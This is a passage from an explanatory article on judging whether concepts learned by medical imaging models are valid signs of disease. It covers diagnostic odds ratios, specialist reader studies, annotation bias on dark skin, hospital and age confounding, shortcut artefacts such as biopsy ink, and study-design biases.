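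Ring-shaped infiltrates make it possible to estimate how much higher. In the South Indian study, 16 of 18 amoebic ulcers had a ring, as did 62 of the 210 bacterial and fungal ulcers. That gives a DOR of 19.1, with an interval from 4.3 to 86. Suppose that rings were equally common in the infected eyes in Hangzhou, where the comparison group had 383 photographs of other infections and 700 of eyes with none of the four. If 5% of those 700 also showed something like a ring, the calculation would be:

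0.295 × 383 + 0.05 × 700 = 148 of 1,083 photographs

DOR = (16 / 2) / (148 / 935) = 50.5

The three ring prototypes had DORs from 17 to 48, so a doctor who just looked for rings might have done at least as well as the best prototype. The estimate depends on 18 amoebic patients and an invented figure of 5%, so we can't conclude from it that the doctor would do better than the model. It does show that changing the comparison group could account for the whole difference between 19 and 50.

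A fair comparison would use the same photographs for the sign and the concept. Ophthalmologists would mark the sign without seeing the diagnosis or the model's output, and researchers would then calculate both DORs at the same false positive rate. They should also count how often the sign and the concept occur together, since two patterns can have equal DORs in the same patients but seldom appear in the same photograph.

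### Signs that add nothing to other signs

Satellite lesions were almost twice as common in fungal ulcers as in other ulcers in Nepal, but they did not remain in the regression. To see how this can happen, suppose, as an invented example, that satellite lesions occur in 40% of ulcers with serrated margins and 10% of ulcers without them, whatever the infection. A doctor who had already looked at the margin would learn nothing more about the infection from satellite lesions. But serrated margins are more common in fungal ulcers, so satellite lesions would be too. With the rates of serrated margins from Nepal, satellite lesions would appear in 38% of fungal ulcers and 27% of others, which gives a DOR of 1.7.

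Doctors disagree about whether satellite lesions are a sign of fungal infection. According to the review *Mycotic Keratitis* (2021), they are no more frequent in fungal than in bacterial keratitis, but Thomas and colleagues found a difference, as did Hoffman and colleagues.

Skin disease offers a larger test of how much signs overlap. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined four public datasets into SkinLex, whose 20,411 records list which of 48 signs each image shows. The signs include plaques, scale and brown discolouration. The researchers trained a classifier to assign each record to one of nine broad groups of skin disease using only its list of signs.

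With all 48 signs, the classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.829. This fell to 0.711 with only the shape signs, 0.690 with only the colour signs and 0.661 with only the texture signs, so the different kinds of sign complement each other. But removing any single sign made little difference. Wermelinger and colleagues then removed signs one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. They could remove up to 18 signs without significantly reducing the area under the curve, but only eight without significantly reducing average precision, which is more sensitive to errors on rare diagnoses.

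Both numbers depend on how the experiment was set up. The significance test compared scores from 100 resampled versions of the data, and more resamples would have detected smaller losses. The nine groups are also very broad, and 74% of the records fall into the inflammatory group. A sign that separates psoriasis from eczema would therefore be of little use in this task, even though it would be very useful in a clinic. The experiment also does not show that 18 of the signs are useless. Wermelinger and colleagues explain that the classifier can make up for a missing sign with others, and that chance may determine which of two similar signs the procedure removes first.

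Likewise, a learned concept with a DOR of 13 may add nothing to what a doctor can already see from the ulcer's margin. A regression that included both the concept and the known signs would show whether it does, and one that included all four herpes prototypes would show any overlap among them. A redundant concept might still be useful to a model that has no other way to detect the margin.

### How well specialists read photographs

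The 66% figure for specialists telling fungal from bacterial infections in photographs comes from *The clinical differentiation of bacterial and fungal keratitis* (Dalmon, Porco and colleagues, 2012). Fifteen specialists from the Proctor Foundation in San Francisco and the Aravind Eye Care System in India viewed 80 photographs from two clinical trials. Culture had confirmed the bacterial cases, and smears had confirmed the fungal ones. The specialists did better than chance, but they identified the organism's genus only 25% of the time and its species only 10%. They often made mistakes even though an irregular or feathery border was associated with fungal infection in these photographs too.

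Redd, Prajna and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Performance in Visual Differentiation of Bacterial and Fungal Keratitis*, ran a larger version with 66 specialists from 16 countries. Each specialist estimated the probability of fungal infection in 100 photographs from South India, half of them fungal. The average area under the curve was 0.61, and individual results ranged from 0.39 (worse than guessing) to 0.82. Specialists who practised in India averaged 0.72, and the others averaged 0.59.

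The two groups differed in accuracy only on the fungal ulcers. When Redd and colleagues averaged the estimates within each group, the Indian specialists correctly classified 76% of the fungal ulcers and the others 49%, while both groups correctly classified 71% of the bacterial ulcers. Treated as a diagnostic test, the Indian specialists' combined judgement has a DOR of 7.8, compared with 2.4 for the others. Redd and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, because fungi cause nearly half of corneal ulcers in South India but few in temperate countries.

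Whether a concept is recognisable therefore depends on who reviews it. Specialists in Boston might fail to name a pattern that their colleagues in Madurai see every week. Even specialists in one country disagree about which signs are informative. Ophthalmology 360's *Cornea specialists identify key clinical signs linked to microbial keratitis subtypes* describes a 2026 survey in which 67 American specialists considered 61 clinical factors. More than three-quarters of the specialists agreed on only 20 factors as distinguishing one group of organisms from the others. Three of those 20 distinguished fungal infection, including a feathery infiltrate.

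### Annotations that depend on skin tone

Patients' skin tone can also affect which signs doctors record. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, one of the four datasets in SkinLex. They compared images of the same disease on light and dark skin, using logistic regression to estimate how skin tone changed the odds that the annotators had marked each sign.

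| Sign | Odds ratio, dark vs. light skin |
|---|---|
| Erythema (redness) | 0.17 |
| Hyperpigmentation | 6.2 |
| Hypopigmentation | 4.5 |

Two signs that don't depend on colour, papules and scale, showed no clear difference. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the annotators probably missed some of it. Li and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because a second set of descriptions by dermatologists covered too few suitable images and was based on the same photographs. The differences in pigmentation may be partly real, since inflammation more often leaves dark marks on darker skin.

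A model that Li and colleagues trained on these annotations learned the same pattern. In images outside its training set, its odds ratio for erythema on dark skin was 0.25, although it was never given the patients' skin type. Li and colleagues also tried three methods for finding mislabelled images. All three were worse at finding possible missed erythema than a simple baseline that used only how often SkinCon records erythema in each disease.

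A DOR might not reveal the problem either. Suppose that erythema occurs in 80% of patients with some disease and 40% of patients without it, which gives a DOR of 6. Now multiply the odds of annotation by 0.17 for patients with dark skin:

with the disease: 4 × 0.17 = 0.68, or 40% of patients

without it: 0.667 × 0.17 = 0.113, or 10% of patients

DOR = 0.68 / 0.113 = 6.0

The DOR is the same for both skin tones, but the annotated sign misses 60% of the patients with dark skin and 20% of those with light skin. Researchers should therefore report a concept's sensitivity and specificity for each patient group as well as its DOR.

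### Clinicians who judged learned concepts

In a reader study, clinicians look at the concepts and judge whether they make sense. Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, trained a prototype network to separate benign from malignant breast lesions in tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. Two experienced radiologists rated ten of its prototypes for clinical relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated 22 of the similarities the network had found between a lesion and a prototype, and their trust in 22 of its classifications after seeing the explanations. The table shows how many ratings were 3 or higher.

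| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Malignant prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Similarities | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Trust in the classification | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 |

The radiologists rated the malignant prototypes poorly, with an average score of 1.9. The prototypes may be bad, since the network's area under the curve was only 0.66, or they may capture something real that radiologists don't look for. One of the two radiologists said that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs she had studied, and suggested that the computer probably reads a different range of greys.

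The ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a DOR for each prototype could. A malignant prototype with a low rating would deserve a closer look if its DOR in new patients were high, and could be discarded if its DOR were near 1. Berti and colleagues had too few patients for this. Their dataset came from 101 people, with about a fifth in the test set, so the confidence intervals would have been very wide.

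In *CLEAR-HPV*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) studied tissue slides from head and neck cancers, some of which are caused by human papillomavirus (HPV). They took a model that predicts whether a tumour is HPV-positive and sorted its internal representations of small tissue tiles into ten concepts. A clinician review of representative tiles confirmed the identity of five: inflammatory cells, two kinds of connective tissue, basaloid tumour (made of small, dark cells) and keratinising tumour (which produces keratin, the protein found in skin and nails).

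The basaloid concept was more common in HPV-positive tumours and the keratinising concept in HPV-negative ones, as pathologists would expect. These two concepts therefore seem to be both recognisable and clinically valid. But Qin and colleagues selected the five concepts for their consistent appearance and clear identity, so half is not an estimate of the share of concepts a pathologist could name. The model had also learned from HPV labels, which makes some association with HPV status likely. New patients would provide a better test, but one of the two external datasets has only eight HPV-negative patients, which would make the DOR very imprecise, and the other has no HPV-positive patients, so a DOR could not be calculated from it.

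Radiologists were naming parts of neural networks well before these studies. In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify patches of mammograms as normal, benign or malignant. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The researchers selected the 60 units that most often strongly influenced the classification, and showed a radiologist and a medical physicist dozens of the patches that activated each unit most. At least one of the experts named a medical finding for 45 of the 60 units, such as the edge of a mass with smooth margins.

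That is a high proportion, but a unit counted as named even if the other expert saw nothing recognisable in it. Wu and colleagues also compared the names with radiologists' reports on other mammograms. The similarity score was 0.627 for the most influential unit in each image. They give no score for names paired with the wrong patients' reports. That score could also be fairly high, because mammogram reports share much of their vocabulary.

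### Names that fit only the strongest examples

Experts who name a concept usually see the images that match it best. Wu and colleagues used the patches with the highest activation, and Qin and colleagues used the tiles closest to the centre of each concept. This saves time, but the name may not fit the weaker examples.

Suppose a sparse feature is active in 200 photographs of corneal ulcers. An ophthalmologist looks at the 20 strongest examples, sees a feathery border in 19 and names the feature "feathery border". If only 45 of the other 180 photographs have a feathery border, the name is right for 64 of the 200, or 32%. A doctor who later reads "feathery border" in an explanation will usually be looking at an ulcer that doesn't have one. The feature's diagnostic odds ratio could still be high, but it would measure how well the mixture of patterns that activates the feature indicates the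 diagnosis, not how well a feathery border does.

One of the mammograms in *DeepMiner* may show this problem. The network wrongly classified a benign mass as malignant, and the most influential unit was one that the experts had named after calcified blood vessels, a benign finding. The unit may have responded to something else in that image, or the name may have been correct and the network treated a harmless finding as evidence of cancer. The unit's strongest examples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

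A better check is to draw images at random from the whole range of activation, including images where the concept is inactive, and ask readers who don't know the activation whether the sign is present. Their answers give a two-by-two table of concept against sign, which shows how often the name is wrong and how many examples of the sign the concept misses. Holland and colleagues ran an automated version of this check for Glyph, and only about half of the descriptions of imaging features passed.

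### Valid concepts without a name

A concept can also fail to match because no suitable sign exists. I87, the Glyph feature associated with 96 diseases, is the clearest example so far. The 15 unnamed units in *DeepMiner* are weaker candidates, because Wu and colleagues chose them for their influence on the network and did not test each one against patients' diagnoses.

SkinLex hints that images contain useful information beyond the usual vocabulary of signs. In one comparison, the same type of classifier reached an area under the curve of 0.856 with the 48 signs and 0.891 with image features extracted by a general-purpose network. The extra information could include signs that dermatologists have not named, or known signs that the annotators missed. It could also have nothing to do with skin. The four datasets contain different mixtures of diseases, and one includes microscope slides as well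 as photographs, so a classifier that could recognise an image's source would have an advantage.

A doctor who is asked to name a concept can reject it after seeing that it responds to a ruler or the edge of a slide. This check offers some protection against this kind of error, but it is missing when concepts are left unnamed.

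## How a concept can track disease without being a sign of it

In a hypothetical study, two hospitals each contribute 100 patients, with one image per patient. Hospital A is a referral centre where 80 of the patients have the disease, and its cameras leave a small mark on 80% of the images. At hospital B, 20 patients have the disease and the mark appears on 20% of the images. The mark is unrelated to health, so within each hospital it is equally common in patients with and without the disease.

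| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark present, disease present (*a*) | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Mark present, disease absent (*b*) | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Mark absent, disease present (*c*) | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Mark absent, disease absent (*d*) | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| DOR | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

The DOR is 1 at each hospital but 4.5 in the pooled data, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 8.2 and a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Recruiting more patients would only narrow the interval around 4.5. The hospital is a confounder, meaning that it is linked to both the concept and the disease and can produce an association between them. A model that used the mark to diagnose patients would be relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not a sign of the disease.

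Real datasets often meet both conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) points out that scanners and protocols give each hospital's images a distinctive style, and that a higher share of patients have cancer at a cancer centre than at a community hospital.

### Comparing patients within each hospital

The usual remedy is to compare patients only with others at the same hospital. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio does this by calculating the products *ad* and *bc* separately for each hospital, dividing them by the number of patients there, *n*, and adding up the results:

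adjusted odds ratio = Σ(*ad* / *n*) / Σ(*bc* / *n*)

= (64 × 4 / 100 + 4 × 64 / 100) / (16 × 16 / 100 + 16 × 16 / 100) = 5.12 / 5.12 = 1

The result is a kind of average, so it suits a concept whose DOR is similar at each hospital. If a concept had a DOR of 10 at one hospital and 1 at the other, the two separate figures would be more informative.

The correction works only if the dataset records the confounder. If A and B were two clinics in one hospital and nobody had noted which clinic took each image, the researchers would have only the last column of the table, which looks exactly like the result for a real sign with a DOR of 4.5. The method also fails if all the patients with the disease came from A and all the others from B. Every product would then be zero, and no other calculation could separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the disease.

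### Fungal infections in India, bacterial infections in the United States

Wang and colleagues' keratitis data have the same structure, with countries in place of hospitals. Labeling every Indian infection fungal and every American one bacterial, without looking at the photographs, is correct for 81.9% of patients. The researchers' model, which used photographs and seven clinical variables, was correct for 84.5%.

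The next table compares the two. The counts follow from the sensitivities that Wang and colleagues report for each country.

| | India | United States | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve, country only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Area under the ROC curve, model | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Fungal infections that the model called fungal | 909 of 961 | 26 of 87 | 935 of 1,048 |
| Bacterial infections that the model called fungal | 129 of 211 | 13 of 386 | 142 of 597 |
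| Model's DOR for fungal infection | 11.1 | 12.2 | 26.5 |

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 11.4, less than half the pooled figure. Even the DORs within each country suggest better performance than the model achieved on the less common infections. The model missed 70% of the American fungal infections and 61% of the Indian bacterial ones, which are the cases where a doctor who relied on local experience would most need help.

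The model may have used the country as a shortcut. Country was one of its seven clinical variables, but the pattern remained when Wang and colleagues removed that variable and when they used only photographs. The photographs may still contain clues to the country, such as the camera or the lighting. But training a separate model for each country did not solve the problem, so some of the errors may have a simpler cause, such as having only 87 American fungal cases to learn from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between pooled and local results doesn't measure how much the model relied on a shortcut.

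Testing on new patients did not reveal the problem because each test group had the same mix of countries and infections as the training data. A July 2026 version of the study, *Triple-Phase Multimodal Knowledge Aggregation Framework for Microbial Keratitis Subtype Diagnosis*, describes the pooled results as "overly optimistic".

Confounding could affect a single learned concept much more than the whole model. If a prototype responded only to the lighting in the Indian photographs, its pooled DOR for fungal infection could approach 20, the DOR for being in India. Adjusting for country would bring it back to about 1. But the American patients came from four hospitals, and adjusting for country would not remove any confounding among those hospitals.

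### Ink, wires and blurred slides

Some marks appear in an image because a doctor already suspected the disease. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, looked for reliance on such marks in models that take images and text and answer in words. They asked the models whether skin lesions were benign or malignant.

The researchers start with about 20,000 common English words and a list of dermatological terms. A second model scores how well each term fits each image. For each term, the researchers then find the direction in the first model's internal activations that best predicts the scores, and calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the probability that the model answers "malignant". They repeat this on resampled images and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of terms.

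For one model, the terms that raised this probability most included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are spots of bleeding under the skin. The images that best matched these terms showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding. When Janizek and colleagues drew dots resembling this ink on generated images of plain skin, the model became more likely to answer "malignant". But when the prompt included worked examples, the dots had this effect only on darker skin.

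Doctors mark and biopsy the lesions that worry them, so ink would have a DOR above 1 in a dataset that also contains unmarked, harmless-looking lesions. Adjusting for the hospital would not remove this association, because it would arise within every hospital where doctors mark lesions. The confounder is the doctor's suspicion, which datasets seldom record. The same problem affected chest X-rays, where a concept named "wiring" turned out to be pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Patients with these devices are more likely to be ill, but the devices are not signs of disease in the lungs or heart.

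Janizek and colleagues also tested their method on synthetic images of simple shapes, where they controlled which features predicted the label. One feature was strongly linked to the opposite label in training, and they reversed that link in the test images. A method that only correlated features with the model's outputs got the direction of that feature's effect right in 18% of 60 trials, while visual concept ranking did so in 92%. The correlational method failed because the feature now appeared alongside others that did raise the model's score. A DOR has a similar weakness because it also depends on what occurs together in the test images. Visual concept ranking did poorly on features defined by their position in the image.

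Tissue slides also have artefacts. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, trained a sparse autoencoder on 7.7 million patches from slides of breast cancer metastases and prostate biopsies. Only 74 of its 2,048 features were ever active. The researchers and a pathologist examined the strongest examples of each and found that five represented artefacts. In a prostate cancer classifier that used these features, three of the ten features that contributed most contained no diagnostic information and responded to out-of-focus areas and tissue borders.

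Sun and colleagues set the unwanted features to zero and retrained the classifier. For prostate cancer, accuracy stayed at 91.6% and the area under the curve fell slightly, from 0.970 to 0.964. For breast cancer metastases, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.6% while the area under the curve fell from 0.918 to 0.913. The classifier therefore worked almost as well with only the other features. But blur and borders may have been more common in cancer slides than in normal ones, for example if one laboratory supplied more cancers and had a worse scanner. Sun and colleagues did not publish counts of these artefacts in cancer and normal slides. A DOR for each artefact within each laboratory would help explain why the classifier gave the artefacts so much weight.

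Prototypes can have the same fault. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical models, warns that they can come to represent text markers, image edges and coloured skin patches. Developers can inspect the prototypes and disable the bad ones, or use experts' outlines to confine prototypes to the lesions. Outlines would exclude a text marker in the corner of an X-ray, but not ink drawn across a lesion.

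### Age, sex and the optic disc

Age is harder to handle than ink because it can affect both the risk of a disease and the look of the organ. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes much more common with age, and both ageing and glaucoma change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If a model becomes worse at detecting glaucoma after researchers remove age from its internal representation, the model may have treated older-looking eyes as glaucomatous, or the removal may have erased part of the appearance of glaucoma itself.

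Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the first a shortcut and the second an overlap, and proposes a test to separate them. The test uses foundation models, which are large networks that turn an image into a list of numbers suitable for many tasks. A simple classifier learns to predict the disease from those numbers. To erase sex, Sharma finds the average difference between the numbers for men and women and removes everything in that direction. Sharma erases age the same way, using the difference between people under 60 and those aged 60 or over. Sharma then retrains the classifier and measures the loss as the fall in its area under the ROC curve.

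The next step is to pair each patient who has the disease with one of the same sex and nearly the same age who does not. This is an extreme form of the comparison within hospitals, with each pair treated as its own hospital. In the paired data, age and sex no longer predict the disease, so they are useless as shortcuts and erasing them should not make predictions worse. But if the disease itself resembles ageing, erasing age should still make predictions worse.

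Removing any two directions can cost a little accuracy, so Sharma also repeats the erasure after shuffling age and sex among the patients:

excess loss = loss in matched pairs − average loss with shuffled age and sex

Averaging over 20 different matchings reduces the influence of any lucky or unlucky set of pairs.

Sharma tested three models on retinal photographs and three on chest X-rays, with two diagnoses or datasets for each, making 12 combinations. The first results column gives the loss in all patients, and the other two give the excess loss after matching.

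| Diagnosis and dataset | All patients | Matched on age | Matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008–0.022 | Up to 0.008 | Below 0.001 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032–0.090 | None | Not tested |
| Enlarged heart, chest X-rays | 0.016–0.026 | 0.002–0.008 | Below 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | 0.013–0.022 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

Erasing age and sex reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations. Matching on age alone left a consistent loss in four of them, which would have looked like a biological effect, but these losses also disappeared after matching on sex. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the losses in all 12. PAPILA has the largest losses, and its healthy participants are younger than its patients. The models also detected something real in PAPILA, since the area under the curve was still 0.72 to 0.80 in the age-matched eyes.

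A test that never finds an overlap might be unable to detect one, so Sharma created cases with known answers. Choosing younger controls widened the age gap between eyes with and without glaucoma from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For one model, this nearly doubled the loss in all patients, from 0.030 to 0.058, but barely changed the excess loss after matching. Sharma also created an overlap by shifting the numbers for diseased patients in the direction of older age. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess loss of 0.024 on chest X-rays but only 0.007 on retinal photographs, even though the loss in all retinal patients was 0.125. The classifier had recovered most of the erased information from other, correlated numbers.

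The conclusion is weaker for glaucoma than for the chest X-rays. In one model, a planted shortcut produced false excess losses of up to 0.005, so Sharma doesn't interpret smaller ones. On retinal photographs, the excess loss from a substantial planted overlap was only just above this limit, so a smaller real overlap could easily be missed. PAPILA provided only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex. None of the matching accounted for the hospital or the camera.

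Sharma studied sparse features in the retinal model RETFound. Of the 20 features that best predicted glaucoma in ODIR-5K, seven were also among the 20 that best predicted an age of 60 or over, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. The feature that best predicted age in ODIR-5K became one of the best predictors of glaucoma in PAPILA, where the controls were younger. A DOR from PAPILA alone could therefore make an indicator of age look like a sign of glaucoma.

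More training can make a model's disease score track age more closely without affecting its accuracy. When Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on PAPILA, the model's area under the curve stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

### An ophthalmologist's view of the features

Sharma also asked an ophthalmologist to review 19 of RETFound's sparse features. Sixteen were among the strongest predictors of glaucoma, cataract, short-sightedness or age-related macular degeneration, with four features for each condition, and the other three were predictors of age. The ophthalmologist saw the six images that activated each feature most, with boxes around the most active areas, but did not know why Sharma had chosen the feature. She judged 13 of the 19 clinically meaningful and located them on structures such as the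 optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula.

Four of the six rejected features responded to the image border or to poor image quality. One of these predicted short-sightedness well, although it responded to the image border. A doctor can immediately see this kind of problem, which a DOR can't reveal.

Another rejected feature predicted cataract and responded to haze, but the case for rejecting it is less clear. A cataract clouds the lens, and a camera has to photograph the retina through the lens, so the disease directly causes hazy pictures. Blinding protected the review against invented explanations, but it also meant the ophthalmologist could not take this into account, because she did not know the feature was a candidate for cataract. Movement blur in a brain scan is a similar borderline case, since the tremor of Parkinson's disease can cause it. The blur would track the disease at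 any hospital, but it contains no information about the brain and might disappear with a faster scanner.

In a second review, the same ophthalmologist examined 20 healthy eyes from PAPILA, ten with the highest glaucoma scores and ten with the lowest. The cup, a hollow in the optic disc that glaucoma enlarges, was about the same size in both groups. But the people with high scores were 15 years older on average, and their images tended to be worse. She rated the quality of eight images in the high-scoring group and nine in the low-scoring group, and found five of the eight only fair or poor, compared with none of the nine. The score may therefore track image quality as well as age. This finding is tentative because it comes from one reviewer and 20 eyes, but it is a reason to measure image quality in a larger study.

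### When adjustment removes a real signal

Adjustment can expose a false sign, but adjusting for everything can also hide a real one. The two-hospital table shows this if its columns are relabeled by cup size. Hospital A becomes 100 eyes with a large cup, 80 of which have glaucoma, and hospital B becomes 100 eyes with a small cup, 20 of which have glaucoma. A concept that detects large cups, with some errors, is present in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

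With the same numbers as before, the concept's DOR is 4.5 in the pooled data and 1 after adjusting for cup size. But this concept is clinically valid, because it responds to a change that glaucoma causes. The adjusted DOR means only that the concept adds no diagnostic information beyond cup size.

Researchers can't distinguish this case from the camera mark using the counts alone. They also need to know that glaucoma enlarges the cup but doesn't affect which camera a hospital buys. As a rule, they should adjust for things that affect both the disease and the image, such as age or hospital, but not for effects of the disease. Holland and colleagues tried to automate this rule in Glyph by setting a correlation limit for confounders.

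Matching patients by age is also less destructive than erasing age from the features, because it changes only which patients researchers compare. Erasure removes whatever ageing and the disease have in common, which may include part of a real sign.

### Design flaws that raise the odds ratio

The choice of patients and the way doctors confirm their diagnoses can also inflate a DOR. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) measured these effects in 487 studies of medical tests from 31 meta-analyses. Only one study had none of the flaws they looked for. For each flaw, they divided the average DOR in studies with the flaw by the average DOR in studies of the same test without it to get a relative DOR.

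Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, compare these results with the 1999 results of Lijmer and colleagues, who reviewed 184 other studies. The table gives the relative DORs with their 95% intervals.

| Flaw | Rutjes and colleagues | Lijmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases compared with healthy controls | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) |
| Reference standard includes the test | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) | Not studied |
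| Different reference standards for different patients | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) |
| Only some patients confirmed | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) |
| Threshold chosen after seeing the results | 1.3 (0.8–1.9) | Not studied |

The first flaw is a form of *spectrum bias*. Using healthy controls raises specificity, as the earlier example of healthy eyes showed, and including only clear cases raises sensitivity. If researchers dropped the doubtful fungal infections from that example and sensitivity rose from 60% to 80%, the DOR would rise from 8.5 to 22.7, even with the original controls.

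The 4.9 figure is very uncertain because it comes from only five studies of two tests. The effect was large for one test and much smaller for the other. Lijmer and colleagues' figure of 3.0 is more precise, but it covers all studies that recruited patients and controls separately. Rutjes and colleagues found a relative DOR of only 1.1 for such studies that did not combine severe cases with healthy controls, although the interval is also wide (0.4 to 3.4).

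*Incorporation bias* arises when the finding under test helps to settle the diagnosis. Suppose that feathery borders appear in 40% of fungal and 40% of bacterial infections, so their true DOR is 1. A study has 100 patients with each infection, but the laboratory can't identify the organism in 20 patients from each group. Doctors call those infections fungal if the border is feathery and bacterial if it isn't. The 16 with a feathery border join the 80 confirmed fungal cases, and the other 24 join the 80 confirmed bacterial ones:

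| | Labelled fungal | Labelled bacterial |
|---|---|---|
| Feathery border | 32 + 16 = 48 | 32 |
| No feathery border | 48 | 48 + 24 = 72 |

DOR = (48 × 72) / (32 × 48) = 2.25

A useless sign now has a DOR above 2, although it decided only a fifth of the diagnoses.

*Verification bias* arises when researchers confirm only some diagnoses, or confirm them in different ways. In the earlier table of 80 fungal and 120 other infections, the concept had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%. Suppose that doctors take cultures from every patient with the concept but from only half of those without it, and that the study leaves out everyone else. The bottom row of the table falls from 32 and 102 to 16 and 51. Sensitivity rises to 75% and specificity falls to 74%, but the DOR is still 8.5:

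DOR = (48 × 51) / (18 × 16) = 8.5

This may be why neither analysis found a clear effect of partial confirmation on the DOR. Partial confirmation can still cause large errors in sensitivity and specificity. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of heart scans in which the scan result influenced who had the confirmatory test. After statistical correction, sensitivity fell from 98% to 65% and specificity rose from 13% to 67%.

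### Which flaws affect studies of learned concepts?

Spectrum bias from the comparison group and incorporation bias from the diagnostic rule may both have raised the DORs of the keratitis prototypes from Hangzhou. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a risk of incorporation bias in their own data, where specialists reviewed records to diagnose patients without a positive laboratory result.

In pathology, incorporation is hard to avoid. A pathologist's reading of the slide is usually the reference standard for cancer, so a concept that responds to gland shape will track a diagnosis based partly on gland shape. Such a study can show that a concept agrees with pathologists, but researchers need a later outcome, such as recurrence or death, to show that it predicts how the disease will develop.

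Glyph's use of later diagnosis codes mostly avoids incorporation bias but not verification bias. If a radiologist reports an enlarged spleen, the patient's doctors may order liver tests and find a disease that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Another patient with the same disease but a normal spleen may never have those tests, and would count as a control. As a result, the feature for an enlarged spleen would seem to predict liver disease better than it does. Features that radiologists don't mention are less prone to this bias, because they can't prompt anyone to order a test.

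Learned concepts have an advantage over signs that doctors read by eye, because software calculates the activation the same way whatever the diagnosis. A doctor who knows that a culture grew a fungus may look harder for a feathery border. Lijmer and colleagues estimated that knowing the other test's result raised the DOR by a factor of 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9), and Rutjes and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6). The advantage disappears if researchers choose the threshold, or the concepts to report, after seeing the diagnoses.

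None of these factors can be used to correct a prototype's DOR. They are averages over blood tests, questionnaires and scans, and a flaw's effect varies from test to test, so dividing the DOR by 3 would not give its value in a better study.

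## Changing the concept to see whether the model uses it

A study could avoid all of these flaws and show that a concept tracks a disease without showing whether the model uses the concept. Researchers calculate a DOR from whether the concept is present for each patient and whether that patient has the disease. The calculation uses the model's activation for the concept but not the model's diagnosis.

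A model with only two concepts illustrates the problem. Concept A is the one from the earlier example of 300 patients. Suppose that concept B is present in 30% of both groups, and that the model calculates this score:

score = 0 × A + 2 × B − 1

A and B are 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The model diagnoses the disease if the score is above zero.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
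|---|---|---|
| Present in patients with the disease | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Present in patients without it | 10 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| DOR | 12.7 | 1 |
| Weight in the model | 0 | 2 |
| Diagnoses that change if the concept is deleted | 0 of 300 | 90 of 300 |

Swapping the two weights would produce a very different model, but the DORs would still be 12.7 and 1.

The model in the table is useless for these patients. It might come from a hospital where B was a camera mark that happened to accompany the disease. But a large weight on a concept with a DOR of 1 isn't always a mistake. If haze and glare both brighten a photograph, and only haze is related to the disease, a model can subtract the glare to measure the haze more accurately. Glare would have a DOR of 1 and a negative weight, and deleting the glare concept from the model would make the diagnoses worse.

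Replacing the patient's diagnosis with the model's doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a model calls an ulcer fungal whenever it has serrated margins and ignores everything else. In the earlier invented example, satellite lesions occur in 40% of ulcers with serrated margins and 10% of ulcers without them. The odds ratio between satellite lesions and the model's answer would be:

(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 6.0

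The model gives satellite lesions no weight, but they occur alongside the sign it does use. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same.

### Four combinations

Whether a concept tracks the disease is a separate question from whether the model uses it. Each of the four possible combinations calls for a different response.

| | The model uses the concept | The model does not use it |
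|---|---|---|
| **It tracks the disease** | Check for confounders, then show it as a reason | Don't show it as a reason, but consider adding it to the model |
| **It does not track the disease** | Look for a shortcut, or for a correction like the one for glare | Leave it out of the explanation |

A concept that correlates with the disease but has no effect on the model is especially misleading. A doctor who sees a feathery border highlighted may trust a fungal diagnosis that the model based on the lighting. The explanation is more convincing because the doctor knows that feathery borders are more common in fungal infections.

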